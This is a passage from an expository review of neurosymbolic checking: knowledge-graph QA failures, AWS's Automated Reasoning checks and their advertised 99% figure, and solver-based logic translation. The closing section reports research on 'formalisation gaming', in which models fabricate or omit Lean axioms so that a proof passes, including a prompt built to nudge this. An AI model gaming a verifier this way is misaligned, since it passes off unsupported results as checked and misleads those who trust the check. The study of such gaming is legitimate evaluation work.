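The researchers removed direct triples like this from three graphs, left the longer routes in place, and tested six systems that combine a graph with a language model. Most did noticeably worse, even on a graph of simple family relationships. The systems also did better when the triples contained people's names than when random numbers replaced them, which suggests that some of their correct answers came from the model's memory.

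Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, measured how missing triples affected 13 systems on 1,050 questions. For each question, they started with a small graph containing the evidence and removed up to 30% of its triples. When they removed the triples closest to the answer first, every system lost between 10.3 and 21.3 F1 points. Removing triples at random lowered scores by 1.9 to 12.1 points. The largest drop, from 85.3 to 64.0, was for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model that simply read the triples in its prompt.

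These experiments cover missing facts but not outdated ones. An outdated triple may do more harm, because a query that returns last year's office-holder appears to have succeeded, while an empty result gives some warning.

### When absence counts as falsehood

The meaning of an empty result depends on an assumption about the database. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the database does not record is false. This works for an airline's bookings, because a passenger who isn't on the list has no seat. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown. This suits Wikidata, because its volunteers have not recorded everything. Abdallah, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging LLM-GNN Integration for Open-World Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* that question-answering systems have traditionally assumed that the answer must be in the graph.

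*Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether the singer John Prine won a Grammy for his album *Fair & Square*. He did, but Wikidata recorded the award without linking it to the album, so the query found no match. A yes-or-no query in SPARQL returns "false" when it finds no match, and a system that passed this on would tell the user that Prine did not win.

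The same study inspected 15 failures by hand and attributed about half of the verified errors to missing links of this kind. The figure is rough because the sample is tiny and the percentages in the breakdown add up to 110. It also measures how often the graph had a gap rather than how often a user received a false "no", for which there seems to be no good estimate. In some of the other cases, the model answered from memory instead of using the graph, giving an unsupported answer when it should have abstained.

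A system can avoid false denials by answering "unknown" whenever it finds no match. But Wikidata rarely records that something is false, so such a system could hardly ever answer "no". To answer "no", it would need an extra premise, such as a statement that the list of Prine's Grammys is complete, and somebody would have to check that premise.

### Filling the gaps by guessing

Researchers have tried to recover missing facts automatically, which increases coverage but weakens the guarantee. Zhou and colleagues built their test from rules that a program had extracted from the graphs. Under one rule, if A is the father of C and B is the uncle of C, then B is A's brother. This fails whenever the uncle is the mother's brother. The researchers kept any rule that held in at least 30% of the cases to which it applied. The program counted a missing triple as a failure, so the rules may hold more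 often than measured. The test would mark a system wrong for replying "unknown" to a question based on the uncle rule, even though the system would be reasoning correctly.

In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) warn that asking a language model to supply missing facts can introduce invented evidence. Their system instead predicts the missing entity from patterns in the rest of the graph, and a language model chooses among the candidates. It outperformed comparable methods on incomplete graphs, but its predictions are still guesses.

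*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proposes testing whether each guessed triple matches one that the researchers had deleted, and whether a source passage entails it. A triple that passes only the first test is true but unsupported.

### Text that goes beyond the triples

A language model can also add information when it writes the answer, even if the triples it is given are correct and complete. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) gave models between one and seven triples and asked them to express these in English. One researcher checked 110 texts by Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, and a second reviewed the disputed cases. Nine texts (8%) included something plausible that was not in the triples. The researchers found no other kind of unfaithful statement in the sample.

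Some additions are very small. Across the wider set of outputs, models wrote that a player "plays for" a team when the triple gave only a "club", or called a town the "county seat" when the triple gave "largest city". The two language models used as automatic judges caught some rewordings of this kind but missed most other additions. Together they flagged only one of the twelve additions that people had found in the texts by Nemotron and an older model.

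This affects how to interpret a much lower figure. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models write sentences from triples in four languages. The two largest models included unsupported information in only 0.6% to 0.7% of their outputs, while the small ones did so in up to 12.8%. But the judge was another language model, Kimi K3, which gave higher marks than human annotators did. The two studies used different judges and tasks, but the true rate for large models is probably above 0.7%.

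Kochelka and colleagues also changed some triples to make them false. Given a triple that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. This is a faithfulness error but not a factuality error, because the model had instructions to preserve every value. If a company's database were more up to date than the model's memory, the same behaviour would replace a correct value with an old one. Such substitutions were rare, and on average the models were only slightly less faithful to false triples than to true ones.

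### Graphs compared with ordinary text

A graph takes considerable resources to build, so in practice it matters whether it does better than retrieving passages of text. Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, compared text retrieval with and without an added graph on questions about documents, pooling results over four language models. On HotpotQA questions that require linking two documents, both methods gave 97.7% correct answers when the system had found all the evidence. When some of the evidence was missing, text retrieval alone gave 34.6% correct answers and text retrieval with a graph gave 37.2%.

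Those 34.6% are correct answers that the retrieved text did not fully support, so they probably came from the models' memory. On a set of questions about scientific papers, the figure for text retrieval was 58.4%. All of these would count as successes in an evaluation that checks only whether answers are correct, though by a strict definition they are unsupported outputs. On a third set, where memory apparently did not help, neither version answered any question correctly without the full evidence.

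Graphs can also do worse than text. *Enhancing LLMs with Context-Specific Knowledge for Mitigating Misinformation in SMEs* (2026) built a graph-based system and a text-retrieval system from a small collection of documents about Australian businesses. Text retrieval gave more relevant and complete answers, because the documents mentioned few relationships and the graph was therefore sparse. *Generate-on-Graph* (2024) reported that Think-on-Graph, when given an incomplete graph, did worse than the same language model with no graph.

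*GraphLoom* (2026), a system that answers questions about images, gives more favourable results. Its developers split each answer into separate claims and counted those that neither the retrieved triples nor the other evidence supported. The rate of unsupported claims was 25.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and 17.6% for Qwen2.5-VL, two models that interpret images. *GraphLoom* had a lower rate than either and also beat the other graph-based systems in the comparison, but it includes a step that checks and revises its answers, so the graph may account for only part of the improvement.

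### Is the graph to blame?

Defenders of knowledge graphs can reply that hardly any of these errors come from symbolic inference. The database correctly executed the query it received, but the query was wrong or the fact had never been entered. Luo and colleagues take a similar view of their own system's failures, and expect it to improve with more complete graphs and models that reason better.

*SAGA* traced all 111 of SPINACH's wrong answers to the formal query rather than the database. Missing facts are a separate problem. El Khatib and Difallah found that their method kept its advantage on incomplete graphs whichever language model they used, and concluded that stronger models alone cannot make up for missing evidence.

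The reply works less well when a language model reads the triples and writes the answer. Given the complete evidence, the four language models that Wang and colleagues tested directly scored only 81.2 to 90.0 F1 points, and they averaged 54.5 on questions with several correct answers. These were small models from 2024, and the scoring required exact wording, so current models would probably do better. But Nemotron-3-Ultra, a large model from 2025 or later, added unsupported details to 8% of its texts even when it had all the right triples and no query to write.

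Zhou and colleagues describe a system that was asked for the spouse of the actor Ian Holm. It retrieved the triple spouse(Ian Holm, Penelope Wilton), along with many others about people nominated for the same awards. It answered "Marriage", apparently because some of the irrelevant triples described types of union. Neither a better query nor better data would have prevented this error. Irrelevant facts can also hurt systems without a language model. When Wang and colleagues removed triples around the entity in the question, the score of NSM, an older neural network for searching graphs, rose by 24.1 points.

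An earlier analysis, *Mindful-RAG* (2024), likewise attributed most failures on WebQSP to the language model's reasoning and not to the structure of the graph. Many of WebQSP's reference answers are wrong, so that finding is weaker than it once seemed.

The reply therefore applies much better to a system that prints exactly what the database returns, and reports an empty result as "no answer found", than to the other designs. Such a system's false statements can come only from the query or the data, and engineers can inspect both. It answers fewer questions, though, because it can't fall back on a language model's memory when a fact is missing. Asked who plays Ken Barlow, it would have missed the correct answer, William Roache, but it would also have avoided the wrong answer, "Ken Barlow".

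## Amazon's logic checker for company policies

Knowledge graphs store facts, but a question about refunds, parental leave or a mortgage usually depends on rules and on the customer's circumstances. In August 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, began selling Automated Reasoning checks, a product that checks answers to such questions. It translates a chatbot's finished answer into logic, and a solver tests it against a logical version of a company's written policy.

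AWS's launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, first posted in November 2025) explains how the product works and how its developers tested it. In their main test, the checker approved 14.9% of the correct answers.

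### Turning a policy into rules

The software splits the policy into short passages. For each one, a language model picks out the statements that logic can express and writes them as rules in SMT-LIB, a standard notation for solvers. If the result isn't valid SMT-LIB, the model gets the error message and tries again. The software then combines the rules from all the passages, merging variables that seem to mean the same thing and renaming those that share a name but not a meaning. In one trial, it produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a 274-page document.

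AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, part of the product's documentation, gives this rule about parental leave:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

SMT-LIB puts each operator before the things it connects, so the rule means that anyone who works full-time and has worked there for more than 12 months is eligible.

Each variable also has a plain-English description, which helps the models match a customer's words to the right variable. If the description of tenureMonths is only "How long the employee has worked", a model may fail to turn "2 years" into 24. AWS considers these descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation.

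### Turning an answer into a verdict

Suppose an employee writes that she works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and asks whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot answers yes. A language model translates her circumstances into the premises isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the chatbot's answer into the claim eligibleForParentalLeave = true. The solver then checks whether the rules and premises entail the claim, and finds that they do.

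The checker takes the premises as given. The answer passes even if the employee actually works part-time, because approval means only that the answer is correct if what she said about herself is true.

AWS warns in its documentation that the translation may contain errors. To catch them, three language models translate the same exchange separately, a method that An and colleagues call redundant translation. A solver compares the results by meaning, so "more than 12" and "not 12 or fewer" count as the same. Each reading's confidence score is the share of the three translations that support it, so a reading supported by two of them scores 2/3. By default, the checker evaluates only readings that all three support, though customers can lower this threshold.

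Redundant translation catches a mistake that only one model makes. If all three models mistranslate a sentence in the same way, they agree on the wrong formula, and the checker gives it full confidence.

The checker can return seven verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | What AWS advises |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises entail the claim | Show the answer, after looking for parts that the models could not translate |
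| Invalid | The rules and premises entail the opposite | Rewrite or block the answer |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | Add the missing conditions, ask the customer, or add a caveat |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other | Look for the contradiction in the question or the policy |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few of the models agree | Improve the descriptions, or ask the customer |
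| NoTranslations | The policy has no variables for some or all of the text | Add variables if the text is relevant |
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long or complicated | Shorten the text or split the policy |

Only Valid counts as an approval. The solver has to rule out Impossible first, because contradictory premises would otherwise let any claim through.

### A park ticket for $35.40

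The paper illustrates the process with an invented policy on park admission:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission fee with credits. A credit is worth $1 and costs 60 cents, and the park sells them in fives. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%.
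- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers "No, $35.40 is not enough." Whether that is right depends on credits:

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount (40% or 25%) | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Money spent before tax | $32.50 | $23.125 in cash and $9 on credits, or $32.125 |
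| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

With 15 credits, the visitor can get in with six cents left. The checker returns Satisfiable, along with one scenario in which the visitor can enter and one in which they can't. When An and colleagues gave the same question to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two older language models, both judged the chatbot's answer valid. Both calculated the price without credits correctly, then dismissed credits because they reduce the discount.

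The solver would also return Satisfiable for a plain "Yes", because the visitor might not buy any credits. It treats the number of credits as an unknown fact about the visitor, although the visitor can choose how many to buy. The answer has to mention the credits to pass.

The verdict also depends on how the model translates the line about tax. The paper applies the tax to the money the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the admission fee instead, the same 15-credit plan would cost $35.94, which is over budget.

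### Ten wrong approvals

For their main test, An and colleagues adapted ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. They made faulty answers by editing correct ones mechanically, for example by removing a condition or changing yes to no. They also included 14 questions with no answer in the documents. This gave them 563 items, of which 377 were correct. Nobody reviewed the rules the software extracted. Language models can translate the same text differently on different runs, so the researchers tested every item three times, for 1,689 decisions in total.

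The checker approved 179 answers, of which 169 were correct and 10 were faulty. Three measures describe this result:

- The soundness score is one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions give 99.4%.
- Precision is the share of approvals that are right, which is 169 out of 179, or 94.4%.
- Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker approves, which is 169 out of 1,131, or 14.9%.

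The soundness score, despite its name, does not measure whether the solver's inference is sound. If the solver worked correctly and the test labels were right, all ten errors arose when a language model translated the policy or the answer.

The table compares Amazon's checker with some of the alternatives in the paper. A language-model judge reads the policy and the answer and gives a verdict without using a solver. LINC, Logic-LM and Proof of Thought are older hybrid systems that translate the policy again for every question. The last two rows show hypothetical checkers, added for comparison.

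| Checker | Wrong approvals | Soundness score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all three translations agree | 10 of 179 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon, two of three agree | 14 of 205 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| Amazon, one translation | 27 of 344 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges, all agree | 30 of 396 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 49 of 671 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
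| LINC | 1 of 76 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |
| Logic-LM | 33 of 243 | 98.0% | 86.4% | 18.6% |
| Proof of Thought | 189 of 1,006 | 88.8% | 81.2% | 72.2% |
| Approves nothing | 0 of 0 | 100% | Undefined | 0% |
| Approves everything | 558 of 1,689 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 100% |

An and colleagues set a target of 99% for the soundness score, and only LINC and Amazon's checker met it. LINC scored higher than Amazon's checker but approved fewer than half as many answers, partly because it failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 cases. Logic-LM failed in 1,149 cases, while Amazon's checker failed in only five, which is a real advance on the older systems.

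### What the soundness score rewards

A checker that approves nothing gets a perfect soundness score. On this test, a program that approved 3% of answers at random would score about 99.0%.

Much of the benefit of redundant translation comes from approving less. Requiring all three translations to agree raised the soundness score from 98.4% to 99.4% but cut approvals from 344 to 179. With one translation, randomly discarding approvals until 179 remained would have left about 14 wrong ones, for a score of 99.2%. Requiring agreement left 10, so the translations the models agree on are better, but only modestly.

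The comparison with language-model judges has the same problem. If a company took the judge with extended reasoning and discarded three of every four approvals at random, it would be left with about 168 approvals, 12 of them wrong, for a soundness of 99.3% and a recall of 13.8%. Those scores nearly match those of Amazon's checker, although the judge uses no symbolic logic. The two differed in precision by less than two percentage points to begin with, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and newer models would probably improve both the judging and the translating.

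The logic checker justifies its verdicts more reliably than the judge does. When the verdict is Valid, the checker lists the rules that support the answer, and another program can confirm the derivation. When the verdict is Satisfiable, it gives a specific case in which the answer is false. A judge can also give reasons, but they aren't guaranteed to be correct, as the two Claude models showed with the park ticket.

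### How many approvals are wrong

Precision depends on how many of the incoming answers are faulty. In Amazon's test a third of them were, and a good chatbot may do much better than that. The checker approved 14.9% of the correct answers and 1.8% of the faulty ones. If it kept those rates elsewhere, it would give the following results for every 10,000 answers:

| Share of incoming answers that are faulty | Correct answers approved | Faulty answers approved | Share of approvals that are wrong | Soundness score |
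|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,420 | 9 | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| 33%, as in the test | 1,001 | 59 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 747 | 90 | 11% | 99.1% |

The soundness score stays above 99% in all cases, but a customer who reads an approved answer is about 17 times as likely to be misled in the last case as in the first.

With a good chatbot, about 1 in 160 approved answers would be wrong, compared with 1 in 20 of all answers. But the checker would withhold approval from 8,571 of the 10,000 answers, and 94% of those would be correct. A company can therefore learn very little from a lack of approval, unless the checker has found an outright contradiction.

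### Amazon's case for its measure

An and colleagues chose the soundness score over precision because their customers said they wanted to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. These customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day. Precision measures how likely an approval is to be right. The researchers acknowledge that a checker can raise its soundness score by abstaining, so they also report recall.

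This is a reasonable way to estimate total harm. A bank that expects 10,000 questions a day can use it to estimate how many customers will receive an approved wrong answer. But An and colleagues also write that, at 99.4%, Valid verdicts carry enough assurance to "reduce the review burden". A manager deciding whether staff can stop reading approved answers needs to know what share of those answers are wrong. The soundness score doesn't measure that share, which was about one in 18 in this test.

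They defend the low recall by arguing that approving a wrong answer does much more harm than failing to approve a correct one. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that they qualify for a loan at 0% interest, the company may face legal trouble. If the checker fails to approve a correct answer, the system can rewrite it or pass the question to an employee. "Low recall thus means more deferrals, not more failures", they write. Any system that abstains answers fewer questions in order to make fewer errors, and for a bank that may well be worthwhile. It is less attractive for a company that bought a chatbot to reduce the number of employees answering questions. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), which discusses Amazon's approach, also notes that many valid answers may initially be rejected or have to wait for human review.

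### The advertised 99%

AWS continued to cite its headline figure in 2026. Byron Cook, an Amazon vice president and a co-author of the paper, repeated it in a February interview, All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026). In June, AWS again promised "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

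In the published test, the product recognised about 15 of every 100 correct answers, whereas most readers would take the advertised claim to mean that it recognises up to 99. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.4%, while approving everything would have scored 67.0%. Of the paper's overall measures for the product, only the soundness score reaches 99%. The advertisement appeared before the paper, so it may be based on a different test, but AWS does not explain in either notice how it arrived at the number. "Up to" would also cover a result that the product achieved only once.

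### People who check the rules

All of these results come from rules that nobody had reviewed, and AWS recommends reviewing them. Its software flags contradictory rules and unused variables, and it prints the rules in English from fixed templates, so no language model can add anything. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026), since February 2026 reviewers can also trace rules and variables back to the original text. A solver can also generate test cases from the rules. If the rules allow a situation that the reviewer knows is forbidden, the rules must be wrong, because no model translates anything in the test.

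To measure the effect of human review, An and colleagues compared the software's first set of rules for Ryanair's refund policy with a set that people had corrected. They tested both sets on 62 statements. Some came word for word from the policy, a language model wrote others, and three people wrote the rest.

| | Wrong approvals | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 2 of 13 | 84.6% | 25.0% |
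| After review | 0 of 20 | 100% | 45.5% |

One correction involved an exception to the refund policy. The policy first states that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they didn't travel. A later section lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. The software had turned both passages into rules without exceptions, so under those rules a passenger whom the airline refused to board was both entitled and not entitled to a refund. When a chatbot correctly said that such a passenger could get a refund, the checker returned Impossible and listed the two rules. It could not identify which rule was wrong, but its list directed the reviewers to the conflict.

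Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a refund to passengers whose flight is at least five hours late, but does not make clear whether this includes those who waited and took the delayed flight. Only the airline can settle that. Cook names disagreements over what a rule means, along with translation into logic, among the biggest challenges in the field. He says Amazon's own staff have had the same difficulty pinning down the rules of its computing services.

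The review took several person-hours for one airline's refund policy. Its results are encouraging but rest on little evidence. If one approval in ten were wrong, a sample of 20 approvals would still have about a 12% chance of containing no errors. The reviewers had also used some of the tests while correcting the rules, and had held back only about a third. Even with the corrected rules, the checker approved fewer than half of the correct answers.

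AWS has since automated part of this work. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a tool that changes the rules until they pass the customer's tests. This should save time, but rules that pass every test can still be wrong about cases the tests don't cover.

### Rewriting until the checker approves

A Satisfiable or Invalid verdict comes with an explanation, which a chatbot can use to revise its answer. An and colleagues tried this on policies from six businesses, after people had reviewed the rules. The checker classified 9% of the answers as valid at first and 46% after three rounds of revision.

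Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers, which often lack only a condition. For example, "No, $35.40 is not enough" would become "No, unless you buy credits". Within five rounds, revision fixed 69% of the Satisfiable answers and 83% of the Invalid ones, but only 25% of those with ambiguous translations and none of the Impossible ones. Rewording an answer can't add a variable that the policy lacks or remove a contradiction between two rules.

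The 46% figure rests on the checker's own verdicts, and repeated attempts give a faulty answer more chances to be approved. The 14 unanswerable questions in the main test provide some independent evidence, because human annotators labelled them. After up to ten rounds of revision, Amazon's checker had approved an answer to one of these questions, while the panel of three language-model judges had approved answers to nine, and the three other methods in the comparison had approved answers to all 14. The sample is tiny, but this is the strongest result in the paper for using logic. The judges became much more permissive as the answers were revised to satisfy them, while the solver did not. The drawback was again low coverage. On the whole test set, the share of answers that the checker approved rose only from 10.5% to 23.6%, while the panel's share rose from 23.8% to 77.6%.

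An and colleagues also report that numerical tables, cross-references, unstated assumptions, ambiguous pronouns and rules that apply only at certain times are hard to translate without human help. Checking an answer takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, because three models have to translate it. They caution that faulty answers made by mechanical editing may not resemble chatbots' real mistakes, so the measured rates may not hold in practice.

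### The fake doctor's note

The checker can test only what its variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". Suppose a school accepts late homework with a doctor's note, and the rules have a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine. The models translate the sentence into the claim that a student with a note may submit late. This follows from the rules, so the checker may return Valid.

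All three models can produce this same translation because it is the best one the available variables allow. The translation omits the word "fake", so the solver never receives it.

AWS does provide a warning. The checker will probably list "fake doctor's note" as a premise it could not translate, and AWS advises developers in its documentation to check such lists before showing an answer. But when the checker combines several findings, the overall result is the worst finding on a ranking that omits NoTranslations. A developer who reads only the overall result could therefore miss the warning.

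The shop's refund chatbot could run into the same problem. If it wrote "Refunds arrive within 14 days, by bank transfer", and the rules had no variable for the method of payment, the checker could approve the deadline and leave the bank transfer unchecked. The customer would see no sign that the checker had approved only the deadline. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove every untranslated claim or withhold the whole answer, which would reduce coverage further.

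### A report, not a barrier

An Invalid verdict does not by itself stop a false answer from reaching a user. According to the documentation, the product works in "detect mode only", so it returns its findings and leaves the company's own software to act on them. The product also can't check an answer while the chatbot is still writing it, so a company that wants to act on the verdict before users see the answer has to make them wait.

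In December 2026 AWS announced Greenlight, a related service that does enforce its rules. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it blocks an agent's tool calls, such as a command to issue a refund, if they violate a company's policies. A tool call is already structured data, so there should be less to translate than in a chatbot's answer. But customers still write the rules in plain language, and the service looks for gaps and conflicts in them, according to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026). Greenlight is still in preview, and it controls agents' actions but doesn't check whether their statements are true.

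### Other ways to use the rules

When AWS previewed Automated Reasoning checks in 2024, Peter van der Putten of the software company Pegasystems asked why developers would not simply give the rules to the chatbot. He told ITPro that the product was no "silver bullet" but could be a useful extra check in narrow areas with known rules (*AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*).

Two experiments by Amazon staff suggest that showing the rules to a language model helps only a little. When An and colleagues gave their panel of judges the extracted rules instead of the policy document, precision rose from 92.1% to 93.5%, but recall fell from 29.0% to 24.7%. *VERAFI*, the financial system that puts formal rules in its prompt, answered 94.7% of its test questions correctly, and the rules accounted for 4.3 percentage points of that.

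*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) describes a system from IBM researchers in which a solver produces the answer instead. One language model translates the policy into logic in advance, and a second extracts the facts from each question without seeing the policy. The solver then applies the logic to those facts. The logic allows default rules with exceptions, which suits policies like Ryanair's.

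On questions about airline baggage fees, the system was right 94% to 100% of the time with three of the four models the researchers tried, and 61% with the smallest. The same models got at most 38% right when they read the policy and answered directly. On questions about workplace conduct, the solver did not clearly help. Those rules are simple, but the language model still has to judge whether a situation counts as a violation, which is the hard part.

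On income tax, the system got 31% of the questions right with all four models, although the largest had about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. Nair and colleagues write that some of their translated policies have known gaps, and a flaw in the tax rules would explain why a larger model made no difference. The solver still returned exactly one answer to each of the 300 questions, so the system never abstained, and 69% of its answers were wrong.

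Comparing translations can also reveal flaws in a policy before anybody uses it. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had one model translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine several times, and used a solver to look for differences in meaning. Twelve requirements produced conflicting translations. In the paper's example, a requirement gave a temperature range of 33 to 40°C, and the translations differed on whether 33°C and 40°C themselves were allowed. After the model rewrote the twelve requirements more precisely, all of its translations agreed.

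Hall and Eiers also tested how much a solver's feedback helps a model correct its answers. Of 65 questions about what the machine must do, the model got 36 right without feedback. It got 52 right when it could see which requirements it had violated, and 64 when it also received a specific case in which its answer failed. An answer counted as right if it followed from the translated requirements, so an error in the translation would not have lowered the score.

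People still have to spend time checking that translation. *Soteria* (2026), a system that verifies an agent's plans against formal rules, required a few hours of work for each of three sets of policies, mostly to read the policy and check the software's output. When its developers later audited their results, they still found wrong or missing rules.

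## Logic problems translated for a proof checker or solver

A company can translate its refund policy into logic once and pay people to correct the result. Logic puzzles, exam questions and most one-off queries come with their own premises, so a language model has to translate each one from scratch, usually with nobody checking the translation. Researchers have studied this harder task since 2023, mainly with puzzles, because puzzles have known answers.

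### The model describes the problem and the solver solves it

Earlier systems had language models write short Python programs that calculated an answer step by step. This works for arithmetic, but Pan and colleagues argue that it suits logic problems badly, because solving them often means eliminating options or working through cases. In *Logic-LM*, the model therefore only describes the problem. For a puzzle about five books on a shelf, it writes that the blue and yellow books each have a position from 1 to 5, and that blue_book > yellow_book because the blue book is further to the right. A constraint solver then finds an order that fits these constraints.

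Two other systems share this design. *SatLM* (2023) has the model write its description in Python syntax, which is common in training text, with the original English beside the formulas as comments. The comments made the translations more faithful. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) has the model translate each problem into first-order logic ten times. For each translation that runs, the theorem prover Prover9 labels the conclusion true, false or uncertain, and the system takes the most common label.

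To test whether logical notation helps by itself, Olausson and colleagues also had the models write the formulas and then decide the answer without Prover9. This seemed to work no better than asking for the answer directly. The prover made the most difference on long chains of reasoning. On ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated puzzles, GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing once a problem needed more than one step, even with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. With Prover9 it was almost perfect at every length, up to the maximum of five steps.

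### Errors with and without an error message

Olausson and colleagues give an example of a syntax error in which a translation contains both Summer(July4), which treats summer as a property of a date, and Loves(Alex, Summer), which treats it as a thing that Alex loves. Prover9 doesn't allow the same symbol to be used in both ways, so it reports an error. Syntax errors occurred in 13% of GPT-4's translations and 38% of those by StarCoder+, a smaller model.

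Other translations run but have the wrong meaning. In one problem, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. The model translated the second fact as Reads(Harry, Walden), which leaves out that Harry is a person. The rule about knowledge applies only to persons, so Prover9 returned "uncertain" for whether Harry gained any.

Prover9's answer was too cautious but not false. In first-order logic, leaving out a premise can only remove conclusions. A translation that adds or strengthens a premise is more dangerous, because the prover may derive something the text does not support. On the FOLIO problems, which experts wrote in more natural English, GPT-4 with Prover9 identified fewer of the true and false statements than GPT-4 with chain-of-thought, but it was right more often when it answered "true" or "false". In one problem, GPT-4 without the prover found no evidence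 in the premises that platypuses are reptiles, and answered "false" when the correct answer was "uncertain".

The danger is reversed when the answer is an arrangement, such as a staff rota. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) points out that a missing constraint lets the solver return an invalid arrangement, while an invented constraint can make a solvable problem look impossible.

When a translation doesn't run, sending the error message back to the model usually produces one that does. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Draft-and-Prune*, using GPT-4o on logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Without repair, 87.8% of the translations ran and the system answered 36.1% of the questions correctly. With up to three rounds of repair, 97.8% ran, but accuracy was only 36.5%. Accuracy was 45.7% with up to two rounds, so the third seems to have produced translations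 that ran but misrepresented the question.

### English premises in Lean

Nobody checks the translation, so if a faithful one does not lead to a proof, a model could also change it until it does. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this when they translate English logic problems for Lean, a proof checker that mathematicians use. Mathematicians usually start from a large library of existing definitions, but the models had to write every definition and premise themselves.

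The prompts included an example about a blue cat. In slightly simplified form, it reads:

```
axiom T1 : Blue Cat
axiom R1 : ∀ x, Blue x → Nice x
theorem cat_nice : Nice Cat := R1 Cat T1
```

The two axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof, say that the cat is blue and that anything blue is nice. The last line states the theorem, that the cat is nice, and proves it by applying the rule R1 to the cat using the fact T1. Lean confirms that this step is valid. But Lean would also accept a file in which the model had added "the cat is nice" as a third axiom and cited it as the proof.

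Kim and colleagues call it formalisation gaming when an unfaithful translation makes possible a proof that a faithful one would not have allowed. This definition depends only on the result, so nobody has to decide whether the model intended to cheat. They sort unfaithful translations into four categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | The wrong connective, negation, quantifier, direction, scope, predicate, entity or order of arguments | "All cats are nice" becomes "everything nice is a cat" |
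| Fabrication | The model adds an axiom that the text does not state, or makes the conclusion itself an axiom | The text never mentions the cat's colour, but an axiom makes it blue |
| Omission | The model leaves out a premise, or a condition within one | "All cats are nice" becomes "everything is nice" |
| Contradiction | The axioms cannot all be true, so any statement follows from them | One axiom makes the cat blue and another denies it |

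The eight kinds of mistranslation come from earlier research, including a study of 604,000 faulty translations by students, so people make these mistakes too. Kim and colleagues added the other three categories because they studied whole sets of premises, while the earlier research covered one sentence at a time.

### Writing the premises and proof together

The test used 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, whose problems take three to five steps. Each model attempted every problem three times in each version of the experiment and could revise code that Lean rejected.

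In the one-pass design, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. There were three versions:

- In the baseline, the model could answer "true", "false" or "uncertain".
- In the directed version, it had to prove in one run that the conclusion was true and in another that it was false, or else report failure. Faithful translations of consistent premises can support at most one of these proofs.
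- The nudged version added a hint that a "straightforward literal translation" might not be enough, and left out the example of a model reporting failure.

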